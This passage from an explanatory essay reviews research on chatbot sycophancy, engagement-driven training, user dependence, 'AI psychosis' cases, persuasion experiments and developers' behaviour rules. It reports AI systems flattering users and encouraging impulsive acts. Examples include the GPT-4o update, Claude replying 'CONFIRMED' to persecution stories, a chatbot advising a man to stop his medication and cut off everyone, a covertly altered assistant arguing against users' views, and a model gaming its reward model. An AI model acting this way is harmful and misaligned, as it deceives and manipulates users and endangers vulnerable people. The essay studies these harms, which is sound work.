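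According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also led the model to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the new signal, in combination with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

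That was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings. The update had also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. But the explanation fits what Meta found about thumbs-ups, and the journalists report that OpenAI's own teams similarly concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

Users' reactions also influenced OpenAI's decision to release this version. The company had made many candidates and tried the best few on a small share of users, a standard procedure known as A/B testing. Four employees told the journalists that one candidate, called HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH felt wrong and was too eager to keep conversations going. OpenAI released it anyway because users had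 responded well to it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

A/B testing therefore acts as a second round of selection. Chai's app picked the most engaging of four replies, and OpenAI picked the most popular of several models. A company can truthfully say that it doesn't train on return visits even if it chose its model because people returned to it.

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company's ongoing research on emotional reliance was not yet part of that process. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests and promised to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B test results look good.

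Users rejected blatant flattery within days, but this episode may not show that the market will correct sycophancy in general. The version OpenAI restored was itself one of the updates Altman had described as too sycophantic, yet it attracted less public mockery, and millions of people went on using it. Users who find flattery ridiculous are also more likely to complain than those who find it persuasive.

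The episode is strong evidence that users' approval can push a mainstream assistant towards flattery. It provides little evidence about dependence, because the update was available for only a few days and OpenAI published no figures on whether anyone came to rely on it.

### How flattering advice affects people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how flattery from AI models affects users. They first measured how common it is by giving 11 leading models requests for personal advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. One set of requests consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The forum had ruled against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the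 poster in 51% of them.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 people described a quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. This was quite close to ordinary use, because the quarrels were real and people chose their own words.

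People who received flattering replies felt more in the right, by about 62% and 43% in the imagined quarrels and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or repair the relationship, by 28% and 21% in the imagined quarrels and 10% in the real ones. For the real quarrels, these differences were about one point and half a point respectively on seven-point scales. Those are sizeable effects for one conversation, although nobody checked whether participants later apologised.

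Participants nevertheless trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, they also rated its replies about 9% higher in quality. The preprint reports that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's point of view, which may explain the effect on apologies.

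A neutral, machine-like reply affected people's judgement about as much as a warm one, and believing that the reply came from an AI rather than a person made no significant difference. Requiring chatbots to sound less human or to identify themselves as AI would therefore do little to reduce this harm.

The experiments compared a flattering reply with a critical one but had no control group without advice, so some of the difference may come from the critical reply making people doubt themselves. "Promotes dependence" is also a strong title for a study that measured trust and willingness to return after a single interaction. People can plan to use a product again because it seems helpful without finding it hard to stop.

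People gave better ratings to replies that made them less willing to apologise. If a company uses such ratings as a reward, it will train the model to give more of those replies. The problem seems to extend beyond laboratory experiments on quarrels, since Anthropic found that real users rated potentially disempowering chats more favourably.

### When satisfaction is a good guide

Most of the time, what satisfies users is also good for them. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A person who gets working code or a clear explanation has good reason to approve. Even in the invented example, candour earns more approval from 98% of users. A developer that ignored users' reactions altogether would probably build a worse product, and might replace their preferences with its own.

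The companies' experiments support this objection. At Chai, rewarding the model for avoiding unwanted replies increased retention more than rewarding it for prolonging conversations. While Meta was increasing engagement, its characters' violations of users' instructions also fell from 26.6% to 5.8% over seven versions. Needless refusals in real users' conversations fell from over 20% to under 5%. These improvements probably account for some of the additional use, and it would be strange to call them addictive design.

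But satisfaction is a better measure of how well a chatbot serves the average user than the unusual one. Vecchione and colleagues found that people who used chatbots for emotional support valued the quick replies and the help in putting feelings into words. Some of the same people reported dependency and one-sided validation, and they kept using the chatbots despite knowing the risks. A thumbs-up from one of them reflects the benefits but not these harms.

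Satisfaction also becomes a worse guide the harder a company optimises for it. Version 12 of Meta's model got excellent scores from a reward model that had worked well until then. Before training, the replies people like best may well be the most helpful ones. Training then pushes the model towards replies that people like even more, and some of those will flatter them or tell them what they hoped to hear. A system built to maximise approval can therefore cause problems even if approval and benefit usually coincide.

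### Rewards that track long-term benefit

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, but did not explain how it would measure that.

The simplest correction is to reduce the reward whenever a reply agrees with the user for no good reason. In the invented example, a penalty of more than 0.25 on flattery would make candour the better choice even with vulnerable users. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a correction of this kind and proves that it is the unique optimal solution in the idealised setting. It also cites earlier work in which such penalties reduced sycophancy in practice. Unwarranted agreement is hard to detect reliably, because users are often right and should be told so. A penalty on agreement would also not address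 other tactics, including the hint of "one more thing" that kept people talking in the farewell experiment.

A developer could instead pursue users' approval less aggressively, as Meta does with its 65% ceiling. This protects vulnerable users but makes training less beneficial for everyone else. If β were 1 instead of 0.1 in the invented example, the trained model would flatter vulnerable users only 12.5% of the time, barely more than the original 10%. It would also flatter ordinary users about 9% of the time, so they would get almost none of the improvement that training could have given them.

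Delayed feedback comes closer to what OpenAI promised. A company could ask people a month later whether the chatbot's advice had helped, or whether they were happy with the time they had spent using it. But it is hard to tell which replies deserve the credit. Someone who receives 20 replies a day gets about 600 in a month, and a single answer at the end provides very little information about any one of them. Delayed measurements are also slow and expensive. To measure retention at 30 days, Chai had to keep thousands of people on the same version of its chatbot for the whole month. A survey would also miss many of the people who had stopped using the chatbot.

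Even perfect data on long-term satisfaction might not prevent a model from learning to foster dependence, because people who depend on a chatbot may sincerely say they are satisfied with it. A model trained over months of conversation could also earn a higher reward by gradually making its users easier to please. Williams and colleagues note that some researchers expect manipulation to be worst when training covers long periods. When they trained models on conversations of up to ten steps, they did not find significantly more harmful behaviour than with one or two steps, but the training was too unstable to settle the question.

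Better evidence would come from outside the conversation. A company could check whether the user made up with their sister, finished the course they were studying for, or cut down on using the product after saying they wanted to. Some of this would require intrusive data about people's lives, but checking whether someone cut down would not, because users could set their own limits and the company already knows whether they kept to them.

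Companies could also use such measures to test models instead of training on them. Meta noticed the failure of version 12 only because it had a measure separate from the reward. If a company rewarded its model directly for low scores on a dependence questionnaire, the model might learn to steer users towards reassuring answers. A questionnaire that played no part in training would be harder to game, provided the company did not keep trying new versions of the model until one happened to pass.

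## Whether heavy use causes dependence and harm

A company that tests whether users depend on its chatbot still has to work out whether the chatbot caused the dependence. Lonely people may use chatbots more than other people do, so loneliness among heavy users does not show that the chatbot made them lonely. Researchers can address this problem by randomly assigning people to different chatbots. In trials lasting three or four weeks, the chatbot people were assigned made a small difference to their attachment and almost none to their wellbeing. Company records and case reports describe much more serious harm, but provide much weaker evidence of what caused it.

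### A month with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral and professional voice, or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. They also randomly assigned some participants a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and others an impersonal one, such as how historical events had shaped technology, while the rest could talk about anything.

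Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use", meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences. People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use.

That result is only a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial, because participants chose how long to chat. Fang and colleagues adjusted for people's earlier scores, but they couldn't adjust for what happened during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week would probably feel lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more.

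The comparisons between versions and topics are closer to a real experiment. Among people who chatted for the same amount of time, those using either voice version were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those using text. Personal topics left people slightly lonelier than open-ended conversation did, but less dependent. These effects were small, with no coefficient larger than 0.11.

Even these comparisons are flawed, because the version people used affected how long they chatted. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, and users of the engaging voice averaged 6.16. A text user who chatted for six minutes a day was therefore unusually keen, while a user of the engaging voice who chatted that long was typical. If keen people are also more prone to dependence, comparing the two makes text look worse than it is. Holding time constant also hides any harm that a voice does by keeping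 people talking.

The difference in time spent is also a randomised result. The engaging voice increased daily use by about 40% over text, although some of that may only reflect that hearing an answer takes longer than reading one. People also used the engaging voice about 11% longer than the neutral voice, which is harder to explain by listening time because both are spoken.

Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial cannot compare using ChatGPT with not using it. On average, loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the month, but the time of year could explain that. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by the same team, reports that 2,539 people joined the trial, so fewer than four in ten completed it. Those who left may have been the ones who found the chatbot tedious or upsetting.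 The researchers also first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, so they missed any attachment that formed in the first few days.

The trial's biggest limitation is probably that hardly any participants used the chatbot much. Phang and colleagues divided participants into tenths by total use and found significant increases in dependence and problematic use in the highest groups. But the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, less than a third of the highest average reported for Character.AI. The trial therefore provides no direct evidence about people who chat for most of their waking hours, as some of those who contacted Meetali Jain's organisation had done.

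### Whether wanting grows while liking fades

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether people come to want a chatbot more while liking it less. Most of the team worked at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

The researchers controlled how friendly the chatbot was with a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to the internal workings of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. Adding the pattern made the chatbot joke, claim feelings and life experience, and show a personal interest in the user, while subtracting it made the chatbot cold and formal. They multiplied the pattern by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 to produce five levels of friendliness. This worked better than written instructions, because a participant can easily override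 an instruction to be formal by asking the chatbot to "talk to me like we're close friends".

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional subjects or government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again roughly a month later.

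In the first session, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had tired of the warm models and partly because they had grown to like the cold ones. People rated the two about equally helpful throughout.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week participants rated how sad they felt that their conversations were over, and the warm models raised this score by 6 points on average. The score also rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warm ones. By the end, people who had used a warm model were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no such effect a month later.

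Liking fell, and the rise in sadness may mean that wanting grew, but sadness is not a very good measure of wanting. A person can be sad that a pleasant routine is ending without feeling the drive that Robinson and Berridge call wanting. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot.

The researchers also sorted individual participants by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down:

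| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanting did not rise | 13.8% | 18.1% |

In a study by Kirk and colleagues, wanting the chatbot rose for 68% of participants and liking it fell for 41%. If the two changes were unrelated, about 28% of participants would show both by chance. The observed figure was 23%, which is no evidence of a special process. Kirk and colleagues describe this group as showing signals of dependency, but it would be a mistake to report 23% as the share of users who become dependent.

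The difference between the randomised groups is better evidence. For every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more showed the worrying pattern. When people also discussed emotional subjects with the warm model, it was one more in every 11. This suggests that a friendly design can cause a mild version of what critics fear, though most people who showed the pattern would have shown it with a cold model too.

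When the researchers tested the steered models on standard questions, the friendlier ones were also much more sycophantic, so flattery rather than friendliness may account for some of the attachment.

Most of the effects peaked at a friendliness dose of 0.5, so more friendliness did not always produce more attachment. People found the friendliest model rather off-putting. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 had a dose of about 0.28. A company tuning its chatbot for appeal would therefore have had reason to make it somewhat warmer, which would also have brought it closer to the dose that produced the most attachment.

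The warm models made people feel slightly better straight after a conversation, but using them for a month did not improve or damage mental health. The average differences from the cold models in emotional and social health were close to zero, and the trial was large enough to rule out an effect of much more than a tenth of a standard deviation. People who discussed emotional subjects ended the month with emotional health 0.06 of a standard deviation worse than those who discussed policy, a difference that would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. The people who discussed emotional subjects did no worse than people who had only one session, so these conversations may simply have done them less good than another use of the time.

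These trials compared one chatbot with another, but *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day or played word games. The companion made no overall difference to loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. A trial this small could easily miss a modest effect, but its result is some evidence against the view that companions are addictive by nature.

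In all of these trials, researchers told people to use the product, and Kirk's team paid its participants £12 an hour to do it. People show dependence when they keep using something they have tried to give up, and researchers can't observe that in a trial with a daily quota.

### What companies find in their own records

Company records cover people who use chatbots as much as they like. Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations to detect signs such as affection, loneliness and requests for emotional support. They concentrated on roughly 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Even in this group, most people triggered the typical classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

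Over periods of up to three months, signs of emotion in heavy users mostly stayed level or declined, though they increased in a small group. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or events in these people's lives had caused the increase.

The same paper shows why records can mislead. Among ordinary ChatGPT users, voice conversations triggered most of the classifiers three to ten times as often as text conversations did. But in the trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random, text conversations were more emotional. The most likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice, not that voice draws out emotion. Comparisons between heavy and light users have the same weakness, and most of them have no randomized trial to check them against.

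OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment. Some users fall into more than one group, so adding the percentages would count them more than once.

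These percentages are small, but they apply to a very large number of users. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's February 2026 figure of 900 million weekly users. At that size, 0.07% is 630,000 people. When the estimates came out, Platformer calculated 560,000 from 800 million users. The increase reflects only ChatGPT's growth, because both calculations use the rate from October 2025.

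Some people become psychotic or manic whether or not they use a chatbot, and many of them will happen to use ChatGPT, so it would be wrong to say that ChatGPT makes 630,000 people psychotic every week. Estimating the harm would require knowing how many of the 630,000 would have been just as ill without ChatGPT, and OpenAI's figures do not include that comparison. They also do not show whether the same people appear every week or new ones keep replacing them.

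Many of the 630,000 may not be ill. OpenAI warns that when a condition is very rare, even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 300 in every million users are psychotic or manic, and that the classifier catches 240 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the others, that adds about 500 people. OpenAI would then report a rate of 0.074%, but two-thirds of the people flagged would have neither condition. The figure can also be too low, because it leaves out people who never mention their delusions to ChatGPT.

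OpenAI also estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model had cut undesirable replies on emotional reliance, as judged by its own guidelines, by about 80%. This estimate covers only the model's replies and doesn't show that users became any less attached.

For *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers and two outside collaborators analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used a model to classify conversations by whether they could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe risk was distorted beliefs, which could arise if Claude, for instance, confirmed a user's delusion or supplied invented information. This risk appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. About one conversation in 300 had signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

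The similarity between Anthropic's 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% is a coincidence, because OpenAI counted people and Anthropic counted conversations, and a person with a delusion might have dozens of conversations about it. Anthropic's classifier is also fairly rough. Its ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, but the scale has only four levels, so a "severe" rating counts as a success even if a person would have chosen "moderate".

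About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to disempower the user, compared with under 1% of those about software. The study also found people who consulted Claude about nearly everything, down to whether to shower or eat first. Some kept coming back after saying they meant to act independently, which is closer to compulsive use than anything the trials measured. This was rare. In about a quarter of the conversations with at least moderate reliance, the user's other sources of support seemed to have collapsed. These people may well have turned to Claude because they had nobody else.

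The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Disempowering potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have been partly responsible, but the rise continued for months, and the people giving ratings may have changed. For example, if models made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people would complain about them, and emotional conversations would make up a larger share of those rated.

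Users tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations highly. Ratings stayed above average even when a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, but were well below average when a user had acted on Claude's advice in ways that often brought regret. One person who had sent a message that Claude drafted said afterwards that "it wasn't me". Someone whom a chatbot has persuaded of a conspiracy theory has no reason to give it a low rating, unlike someone who regrets sending a message it wrote.

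Both companies have an interest in how these numbers look, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis on the original conversations. Still, neither set of results is especially flattering. The greater risk is probably that the companies left out important information, such as how many users had tried to cut down and failed.

### A year with Character.AI

A month may be too short for a chatbot to displace anyone's friends. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of those, 108 had stopped using the app. Among those who continued, the number who described their relationship with chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

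The intensity of people's chatbot use at the start of the study did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later. But intensive users tended to remain intensive users, and people who used chatbots intensively at the end of the year had slightly lower wellbeing. They also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically accounted for most of the difference in wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that AI companions displace human company.

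That interpretation is reasonable, but the study can't confirm it because the researchers measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later wellbeing in the same survey, so the order of events is unknown. A person who became depressed in month eight might have stopped seeing friends and then turned to Character.AI. In the Chinese study of younger teenagers, depression came before dependence on AI, not the other way round. The effects that Zhang and colleagues found were also tiny, around 0.02 or 0.03 of a standard deviation, and nearly two-thirds of the original group did not answer the second survey.

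People's accounts suggest that loneliness often comes before heavy use. A remote worker in the study by Vecchione and colleagues said that having very few contacts with the outside world sometimes led them to rely on Claude as a "pseudo friend". But relying on an AI in this way may also lead someone to put less effort into making friends. Loneliness and heavy use could therefore worsen each other in the same person, and it would be hard to separate the two effects with two surveys a year apart.

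### Delusions and the clinical evidence

The most serious harm people attribute to chatbots is delusion. According to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), cases known as "AI psychosis" typically involve false beliefs but not the hallucinations or disordered thinking that also occur in psychosis.

Morrin and colleagues, most of them at King's College London, analysed 185 accounts of harm that the Human Line Project, a support group, had collected through its website. About half came from users and half from relatives, partners and others who knew them. Clinicians judged that 102 of the accounts described delusions. Among these, grandiose beliefs, such as having made a great scientific discovery, were more common than beliefs about persecution. Of the 102 accounts, 47 involved a belief that the AI was conscious, and 50 described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs.

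The consequences were often severe. More than half of the 185 accounts mentioned social isolation, a third mentioned a relationship breaking down, and about one in six mentioned losing a job. Four of the accounts from other people described a suicide.

Previous mental illness appeared in 32% of the accounts, and previous psychosis in 6%. These figures may be too low, because the accounts were free-form and people may have left out a diagnosis or not known about it. Users reported a previous psychiatric diagnosis in 55% of their own accounts, while other people mentioned one in only 9% of theirs. The low overall figures are therefore weak evidence that chatbots make healthy people ill.

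The accounts also came from people who already blamed a chatbot and had looked for somewhere to say so. Nobody verified the diagnoses, and the raters agreed only moderately on which accounts described delusions. Morrin and colleagues present the study as an early warning signal and say that it cannot establish causation or how common such harm is. Two authors had received OpenAI funding for other research, and another runs the Human Line Project, so these connections could bias the paper in either direction.

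The timing of the reported harm fits the theory that chatbots contribute, but it is weak evidence. In most of the 86 accounts that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o and gave ChatGPT the ability to draw on earlier conversations. However, the survey opened in August 2025, when people would naturally have reported recent events, and the number of users was growing throughout.

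Many patients in case reports had risk factors other than chatbot use. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists a 26-year-old woman who developed psychosis centred on "digitally resurrecting" a dead sibling through a chatbot, after 36 hours of lost sleep and a return to stimulants. It also lists a 41-year-old man who had already had a drug-induced psychosis and was barely sleeping. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* attributes the psychosis to substance use. Lost sleep and stimulants can cause psychosis without chatbot use. But another man in *Lost in Delusion* had no reported history of mental illness, only a recent breakup. The chatbot advised him to stop his prescribed medication, take more ketamine and cut off everyone he knew, which is dangerous advice whatever started the delusion.

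In some cases, the illness clearly came before the heavy chatbot use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Doctors diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication. He began spending most of his evenings alone with an AI only after that. In such cases, the chatbot cannot have caused the original illness, but it may have made the illness harder to treat.

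Delusions have also long featured the technology of their day. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that patients in earlier decades believed that radio or television was sending them personal messages. Chatbots are now so widely used that psychiatrists would see many psychotic patients who had confided in ChatGPT even if AI had no effect on psychosis. An October 2025 survey cited in the case report on substance-induced psychosis found that over a third of British adults had used a chatbot for mental health support.

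A patient who thought a newsreader on the radio was speaking to him got no reply when he asked for confirmation, whereas a chatbot may tell him that he is right and help him work out the details. Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026) propose such a feedback loop in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, after reviewing 35 reported cases. The same pattern appears in Anthropic's records, where users bring increasingly elaborate stories of persecution and Claude answers "CONFIRMED". The feedback loop therefore describes some conversations, but this does not show that it turns a passing suspicion into an illness. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, concludes that the existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

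### The average user and the vulnerable few

The trials and the case reports don't really contradict each other, because the trials were far too small to detect rare harm. If 0.07% of the people in Kirk's main trial had resembled the users OpenAI flagged for psychosis or mania, that would have been one or two people, spread across five versions of the chatbot. If a warmer model doubled the rate of such crises from 0.07% to 0.14%, a trial would need about 34,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A university is unlikely to run a trial that large, and an ethics committee would have good reason to object. Companies already compare versions of their models on very large groups of users, so they could look for such a difference far more easily than anyone else.

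For the average adult, the evidence is fairly reassuring. Talking to a chatbot for a few minutes a day over a month does not measurably damage mental health, even when researchers make the chatbot friendlier than usual. It can create a slight attachment, which is stronger when the chatbot is designed to be warmer. Companion chatbots can also relieve loneliness in the short term. This evidence is of little use for judging the effects on people who chat for hours every day, on children, or on anyone over several years, and the trials used models that are now old.

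It is well established that chatbots have sometimes encouraged delusions in a small minority of users and given them advice that could have killed someone. Some users also depend on a chatbot for the simplest decisions and return to it after resolving not to. Nobody has shown how often chatbots caused these problems rather than attracting people who already had them. Developers do not need to settle that question before acting, because a chatbot should especially avoid telling people they are right when they are already losing touch with reality.

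## Whether more capable models raise or lower the risk

Companies have released far more capable models since those trials, and it is unclear whether this makes dependence more likely. A chatbot that remembers its user for years, speaks in a natural voice and can predict which arguments will persuade them could be very hard to leave. But a better model can also recognize when someone is in distress and follow a subtle instruction such as "comfort them, but don't become their only friend". A model that can detect loneliness could use the same ability to keep a user talking or to encourage them to call someone, so the risk depends heavily on what its developer trained it to do.

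### Memory and voice

If more capable models raise the risk, memory should be one of the clearest ways they do so. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group used a chatbot that kept nothing between sessions, a second used one that received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third used one that received a profile based on a long questionnaire about their lives.

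People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, but closeness grew just as fast without memory as with it. Memory had some smaller effects. With memory, the number of personal details people revealed rose faster, and they accepted slightly more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions in a task at the end. Akbulut and colleagues summarise a similar result from Kirk's month-long trial, in which memory made people see the chatbot more as a friend than a tool but did not make it more appealing or affect their emotional health.

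By the end of the five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Comfort with asking people also fell in the groups with memory and with no personalisation. It held up better in the questionnaire group. One guess is that a chatbot that draws on a large file of facts feels like a machine, which makes it a poor substitute for a friend. Every participant used a chatbot, so the fall might also come from spending a week thinking about difficult relationships.

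The trial tested memory for just five days. A summary of four conversations is very different from the years of shared history that worry Suleyman, so the trial shows only that memory does not create attachment quickly. The evidence on voice is somewhat stronger, since people in the month-long ChatGPT trial talked for longer each day when the chatbot had an engaging voice.

### What persuasion experiments imply for dependence

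Researchers have measured persuasion much more thoroughly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade others for sport or for a living. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated their agreement again. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and averaged eight hours of paid preparation. Many of them returned after practising with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, and AI still moved opinions 4.1 points further.

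The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed. This cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

These experiments did not measure dependence. The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it supplied more information, and people do not usually grow attached to a source of facts. Other results are more relevant to dependence. Participants found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. Conversations with the slowed-down AI still averaged 6.4 turns, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters, though the AI also replied slightly faster. The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over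 five to ten months, but that is less reassuring for companion apps, because a companion can influence its user again every day.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary conditions. They built a general assistant, recruited 3,160 American voters who had used it for four weeks, and secretly altered it for some of those voters. Over the next eight weeks, whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening, the altered assistant argued against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.

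The altered assistant's covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 of a standard deviation. A single open argument about the policy, which some other participants had at the end, moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote, the covert campaign would have shifted support by about 1 percentage point and the open argument by 21. The altered assistant raised the policy in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered it.

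An assistant needs an opening to argue about basic income, but it can flatter someone in a conversation about anything and try to delay every goodbye. A scarcity of openings for policy arguments would therefore not protect anyone from a chatbot that fosters dependence.

Another result is more encouraging, because repeating light nudges did not make them more persuasive. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as others, but were no more persuaded by it. If nudges towards dependence work the same way, a few clingy remarks a week would do little, although flattery in every reply might do more.

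People also slightly disliked the altered assistant. They were more likely to think it was biased and trying to persuade them, and they were about 0.11 of a standard deviation less inclined to keep using it. They sent about as many messages as everyone else, but Velez and colleagues were paying all participants to have at least ten conversations a week. Such dislike might discourage a company from pushing political opinions, but it is less likely to stop one from making its chatbot charming. In the farewell experiments, the tactic that kept people longest did not make them more likely to say they would quit the app.

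### Compulsive use of coding agents

A coding agent could create a kind of dependence that doesn't require affection or persuasion. If the agent usually succeeds, its user has a reason to start another task before bed, and perhaps to get up at two in the morning to check on it, whereas an agent that usually fails is easy to stop using. More capable agents would therefore make this dependence worse, even if their manner were completely dull.

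There is little research on whether more capable models raise or lower the risk. Anecdotes, such as a programmer's account of a sleepless month with an AI agent, can show that compulsive use is possible but not how common it is, and people who stop work at a normal hour have less reason to write about their experience.

The closest studies apply only partly to programmers running agents. The young people in Milton's survey, who used chatbots in general, associated AI dependence with efficiency and delegation, so people can evidently feel dependent on something merely because it is useful. Anthropic's researchers found much less potential for disempowerment in conversations about software than in those about relationships, but their classifier checked for distorted beliefs, values and actions. It might not flag a programmer who has given up sleep to supervise an agent that writes excellent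 code.

Long hours alone would not show compulsion, because programmers also work late to meet deadlines. Failing to cut down or lying about time spent, which were among the best signs for social media, would be more useful. Hobbyists would be easier to study than employees, since nobody pays them to continue.

### The rules that companies write for their models

The argument that more capable models lower the risk depends on developers telling their models to protect users. Anthropic and OpenAI have published documents describing how they want their models to behave.

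Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should not flatter users or "foster excessive engagement or reliance on itself" when this isn't in their genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their own skills. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while showing that it cares about their having other support. Askell and Carlsmith want people to return to Claude as they would to a good friend, because it improves their lives and not because they feel compelled.

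The difference between addictive design and ordinary usefulness also depends on what people would choose on reflection. This standard is good but hard to apply, because Claude has to guess what a stranger would think on reflection, often from a few lines of text. Askell and Carlsmith also warn against lecturing people or being condescending about their ability to make decisions. If a user returns for the fortieth night to discuss the same breakup, Claude could err by saying nothing about the repeated visits or by treating an adult's grief as a symptom.

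OpenAI says its equivalent, the Model Spec, includes a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" matters because a company can sincerely believe that nearly all the time people spend with its product is good for them.

Outsiders can check Anthropic's rule more easily than OpenAI's. Anthropic's rule describes how Claude should treat users, so anyone can test it by talking to Claude. Checking OpenAI's rule, which describes what the company will optimise for, would require access to its training and product decisions.

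Greater capability should help models behave well. A crude model could follow a rule against saying "I love you", but it would take a much better one to distinguish a lonely person who needs company tonight from one who has stopped seeing anybody else. Written rules still do not guarantee good behaviour, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

### How a test for emotional reliance works

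OpenAI defines emotional reliance, in Search Engine Journal's summary, as signs of an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. Its test works roughly like this:

1. OpenAI writes detailed guides to good and bad replies in sensitive conversations.
2. It assembles difficult conversations in which a bad reply could encourage unhealthy attachment.
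3. The model being tested writes the next reply.
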